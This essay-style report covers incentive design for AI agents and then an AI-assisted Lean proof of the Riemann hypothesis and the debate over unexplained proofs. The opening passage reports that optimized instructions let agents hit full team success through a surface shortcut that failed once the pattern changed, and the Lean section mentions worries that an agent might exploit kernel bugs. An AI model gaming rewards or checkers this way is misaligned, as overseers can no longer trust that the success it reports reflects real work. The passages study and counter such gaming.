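The models understood the payoffs almost perfectly, but not all of them acted on that understanding. Opus queried in 46% of the decisions where querying lowered its reward, and Fable in 98%. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Yet Fable had queried in only 27% of the ordinary games, so its frequent querying in the scripted test was a poor predictor of its behavior in a team.

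Rewarding team success can also remove the effort the reward was meant to encourage. Malenfant used an automatic tool to rewrite the models' instructions to raise the game's score. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the most attractive option was always unsafe, and the new instructions were to pick the second most attractive. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern, and to zero when the least attractive option was the unsafe one.

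Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays each game with and without the query. It also creates versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance works in all of them. A query earns credit only if it does better in every version than the best alternative without a query. With instructions chosen this way, Muse and Opus always queried and always succeeded under all three patterns. The smaller OLMo-7B succeeded 42% of the time in the original game, compared with 3% when the tool had optimized the score alone.

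However, the agents did not learn when a query was unnecessary. When the least attractive option was the unsafe one, an agent could choose the most attractive option without a query. Opus still queried every time, although the replays showed that none of those queries improved the result. The method also depends on a trainer who knows the hidden answers and can replay the game, which is much easier to arrange in a small game than in a real project.

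### Information markets as a training signal

When nobody knows the answer, a developer might let buyers decide what a contribution is worth. A human buyer can't inspect information and then choose to forget it, but a language model can read an offer, decide whether to buy it and keep no memory of it. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* suggests letting the model in training sell information to people through such buyers, and using its profit as the reward. The decision to buy could still reveal some of the information, since someone is more likely to buy a report confirming that Bigfoot exists than one denying it.

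Inspection alone doesn't stop a seller from omitting context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives figures that would fit the bridge example. Buyers initially put the chance of a crack at 0.1. A seller's claim raises their estimate to 0.4, but further context known to the seller would lower it to 0.2. Given what they have heard, buyers would expect the claim alone to improve their log score by 0.31, but the claim with its context to improve it by only 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving the context out.

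Their solution for markets lets the buyer's agent go back to the market for advice on whether to buy, and then for advice on that advice, up to a fixed depth. The buyer keeps everything bought along the way. Otherwise, the buyer might learn that raw legumes are toxic but not that boiling removes the toxins, and give up a healthy meal.

In the proposed training, copies of the model speak in turn and receive their rewards at the end. Each reward is how much the statement improved the buyer's decision, judged by everything the buyer has heard by then, minus the statement's price. If one copy makes the claim about the crack and another adds the context, the buyer's forecast ends up at 0.2. By that standard, the first copy made the forecast worse by moving it from 0.1 to 0.4, so it loses 0.05. The second earns 0.09 for the correction.

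Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy makes the most valuable statement that no later copy can profitably correct, and the others stay silent. Developers would then rarely pay for a correction, because the threat of one would keep the first copy honest. The researchers have built a working market server, but their argument for the training method is theoretical.

The method can fail when a true claim is expensive to defend. Suppose the claim would improve a decision by 1 unit, a misleading objection costs almost nothing, and the evidence that answers the objection costs 100 units. The first copy won't make the claim, because another copy would raise the objection and nobody would pay for the evidence to answer it. For a single buyer, that evidence isn't worth its price. If a thousand cities face the same decision, it would be worth 1,000 units to them together,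 but they would have to agree on how to share the cost.

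## Proofs that no one has understood: mathematics in 2026

Until recently, people had to understand a proof to find it, so nearly every new theorem came with someone who could explain it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and computer code. The code was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day mathematicians had confirmed that the proof was correct, but none of them understood it.

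### What the proof established

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When $s$ is greater than 1, this is

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum uses every whole number and the product uses only the primes, so the function contains information about how the primes are distributed. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays close to a standard formula's estimate. The formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498.

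The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four checks, which follow criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November:

1. The code has to state the right theorem. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
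2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Every step has to be valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The last check needed care because Lean itself might contain mistakes. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and during 2026 people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. Some of them worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner had just written a checker that comes with a proof, based on standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false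 proof. This checker also accepted Alpöge's code.

The theorem is therefore about as certain as mathematics gets. But KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted on 22 November that nobody had understood the proof yet. Three days later, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete human explanation.

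The length of the code was partly a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first blamed the lack of a paper on the proof's length of more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that he had made the proof long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. It was actually about 60,000 pages long. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than 0.5% of the original.

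Shortening a proof doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Sernau's team also posted a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long as the compact one. A formal proof can also be long even when people already understand how to prove the theorem. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had known how to prove since the 1990s.

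### What the answer is worth without an explanation

The clearest benefit of Alpöge's proof is that other theorems depended on it. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if it is true, the standard formula's error for the primes below $x$ is always less than

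$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for any $x$ of at least 2,657. Below a million, this limits the error to about 550, and the actual error is about 130. Schoenfeld's limit now holds without the "if", and nobody needs to understand Alpöge's proof to use it.

Yates says that everyone already believed the hypothesis, so the proof would earn little credit if it were scored for accuracy. But mathematicians did not know why the hypothesis is true, and most of them still don't.

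Yates also thinks that mathematical knowledge is valuable in itself, and retells a story about Euclid. A student asked what he would gain from something he had just learned, and Euclid told a servant to give him three coins, since he had to profit from everything he learned. Because the student had learned something, the story is a better argument for valuing a proof that people have studied than for valuing one that only computers have read.

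Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in a panel discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that theorems have no "intrinsic value in the universe" (Quanta Magazine, *Live from ICM 2026*, 2026). Mathematicians value them, and AI companies value them for now because they are good advertising. Even if theorems have no intrinsic value, mathematicians can still value them for their own sake, as people value Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan.

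Kontorovich cares more about what a question leads to. He thinks Fermat's Last Theorem has no consequences by itself, but that trying to prove it led mathematicians to study new number systems in which factorization is not unique. Similarly, whether Euclid's parallel postulate follows from his other axioms looked like a useless question, but 2,000 years of work on it led to Einstein's general theory of relativity.

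An AI result can start new work of this kind. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than $n$. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample. Kontorovich was most interested that people used ideas from it a week later to settle another question, the sum-product problem.

The sum-product problem asks whether a set of numbers can have both few sums and few products. Adding pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different results, but multiplying them gives 42. The first ten powers of 2, starting with 1, have only 19 different products but 55 different sums. The new work disproved mathematicians' conjecture that, for any large set, at least one of the two totals must be nearly as large as the square of the set's size.

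This is good evidence that people can build on AI discoveries. But they did so by extracting the ideas from the counterexample, so this case supports the value of understandable answers more than the value of answers alone. Schoenfeld's limit is a better example of a benefit that requires no understanding.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

Bill Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He thought Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture mattered because they challenged people to develop new mathematics. If he was right, an unexplained proof could do some harm, because a famous problem attracts less effort once somebody has solved it. But the Riemann proof also gives mathematicians the new challenge of working out why it succeeds. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement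 by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be something people can understand and share. Mathematicians value proofs because they give a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. In principle, a person can check the argument alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that in practice mathematicians trust one another about subjects outside their expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

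Their argument shows what the Riemann proof fails to provide, but it is a less convincing reason to put "proof" in quotation marks. Nobody can read 17 million lines of code, but anyone with enough computing power can run the checkers, and an expert can study the short statement of the theorem. People who rely on those checks are trusting machines, with more evidence for that trust than they usually have for trusting the referees of a long paper.

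It is clearer to treat correctness and insight as separate qualities of a proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* argues that a proof can have formal correctness without epistemic value, or the reverse. A flawed proof, for example, may contain an idea that later mathematicians can use. Alpöge's proof is enough for someone who needs Schoenfeld's limit, but it does little to explain why the zeros line up.

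### Why theorems stopped measuring understanding

At the congress, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said that mathematicians have always valued human understanding but have judged one another by proxies for it. The main proxy was proving theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis explains why that proxy worked and why it no longer does.

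Bessis became known for solving a classical problem in his field, the $K(\pi,1)$ conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. He thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions made the proof possible, but by the customs of the profession, almost all his credit came from the theorem. This seemed fair enough as long as solving a big conjecture was good evidence that someone had invented a new concept.

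A calculation with made-up numbers shows how that evidence can disappear. Suppose one in ten attempts at a hard conjecture involves a new concept, and 30% of those attempts succeed. If the other attempts succeed with probability $f$, then

$$P(\text{new concept}\mid\text{proof})=\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times f}$$

When people had to understand a problem to solve it, $f$ was small. If $f$ was 1%, a proof raised the chance of a new concept from 10% to 77%. If machines raise $f$ to 20%, the theorem is just as true, but its proof raises that chance only from 10% to 14%.

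AI proofs can still contain new ideas. Physics World describes an AI proof for an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. They had always approached it through probability theory, but a language model took a different route and proved the result in less than a page. The article compares the proof to those in Erdős's imagined "Book", which are as short and elegant as possible. Anyone who wants to know whether another AI proof is like this one has to read it.

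AI-written proofs can be hard to read. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on AI solutions to the first set of First Proof problems, in February 2026. Litt could usually identify the main ideas in the human solutions, but they were often unclear in the AI ones. He also observed that people tended to invent useful terms and objects as they worked, while the models mostly "just plow ahead".

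*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the same failure as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, developing theories, training students and understanding the world. Progress on one used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians rarely had to say which they cared about. AI companies have strong financial reasons to pursue the goal that is easiest to advertise, and their systems are unusually good at meeting a target without achieving its purpose.

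*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity (2026)* more hopefully suggests that proof dominated mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. If machines can now do much of that checking, someone like Bessis could test a promising definition without writing hundreds of pages of routine details. But mathematicians would still need a way to reward whoever thought of the definition.

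### Moving credit from first proofs to explanations

Tao begins with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a requirement each time he finds a way to meet the goal without helping mathematics. He ends up with five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept it and use it in their own work, and making it part of the textbooks and standard theory. Within a day of its release, the Riemann proof had completed the first two stages and barely started the third.

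Mathematicians now give most of the credit for a proof to whoever finds it first. Tao wants them to give less credit for that and more for explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs and for working them into the standard theory. He also proposes a rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. On this view, a proof that no person can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

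A story from Bessis shows why credit matters. On the morning of his last invited conference talk, he saw how to prove what he considers his best theorem. He only had time to add an informal remark to his final slide, and he hoped a young mathematician would work out the details. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive for anyone else to write it up. A mathematician who spends a year explaining the Riemann proof faces the same problem, because Alpöge and Claude already have the credit for the theorem. Tao's proposal would make the work worthwhile.

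It would also mean changing an old attitude. Bessis quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds", and reports that mathematicians often complain about this attitude in private but uphold it in public.

Tao's rule would be too strict if it stopped people from releasing verified proofs. Sernau's team could shorten the Riemann proof within five days only because Alpöge had released code he could not explain. Holding it back would also have left hundreds of theorems conditional on the Riemann hypothesis for longer. It would be better to let people release and cite a verified proof immediately, but reserve most of the credit for those who explain it. Tao himself lists a registry of formalized proofs among the new tools mathematicians could use.

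*AI Discovery in Combinatorics (2026)* proposes something similar. Its authors have more AI-generated solutions than they can digest, so they want to share them with other mathematicians. Groups would openly discuss which results they planned to work on, then publish a digested version and acknowledge that the discovery came from AI. They would also find out which ideas were new, because AI-generated proofs often fail to credit earlier work.

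Mathematicians also have to decide who can receive credit. Tao quotes the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility should stay with people. According to *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers questions such a blanket rule but also worries that AI could erode expertise and mathematical culture.

### Explanations written by machines

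If machines can both find and explain proofs, paying people for exposition may only move the problem to the next stage. Machines have already begun to write explanations. Rubinstein (2026) wrote *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to that proof, with Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265.

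The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen simpler claims in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. These gaps cast no doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the guide. The guide gives mathematicians an outline of the argument and a list of the parts that still need explaining, neither of which they had when Alpöge released the code.

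AI systems also write for general readers. Claude Fable 5.2 made *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website with interactive pictures, at the request of Casey Dunn at Yale. It starts from a sum that a reader could do by hand. A site like this can teach many people what the hypothesis means, which is much easier than teaching experts why it is true.

Tao expects AI systems to become much better at exposition. He complains that current ones dwell on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones. But he warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, they leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers,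 and he might have learned less from more polished ones.

This is a reason to test machine explanations on readers, but a weak reason to reject them. Many papers written by people are difficult without being instructive, and a machine could learn to mark the hard steps. It might also answer questions, which a printed paper cannot. If people want explanations because they want to understand, a good one is valuable whether a person or a machine wrote it.

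### Testing whether someone understands

Tao's expert-level talk is a practical test, and mathematicians already know how to judge one. But a speaker could rehearse a talk written by an AI system and get through it without understanding much, especially if nobody in the audience understood the proof either. A large audience is not in itself evidence of understanding. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, which mainly shows how much they wanted an explanation.

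Questions that change the problem are harder to prepare for. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that resemble the zeta function. One has the same kind of mirror symmetry, but it cannot be written as a product over primes, and some of its zeros are off the line. Any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail at some step when applied to that function. A person who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to say which step fails and why. Rubinstein's main inequality is a plausible place to look, since it concerns powers of primes.

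The best evidence that people understand ideas is that they use them to do something new, as they did with the sum-product problem. This evidence is hard to fake, but it can take years to appear, and some well-understood ideas never lead to anything new. It will also become less reliable as AI systems do more of the later work. If Claude uses the method of the Riemann proof to settle another conjecture, mathematicians may not understand either proof.

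Journals and funders could combine these tests by giving a modest reward for an explanation that lets readers answer new questions about a proof, and a larger one later if people build on it. To test a guide like Rubinstein's, they could give it to a few number theorists who have not studied the proof and ask them where the argument fails for Davenport and Heilbronn's function. The examiners would need new questions each time, or authors would write guides that answered only the expected ones.
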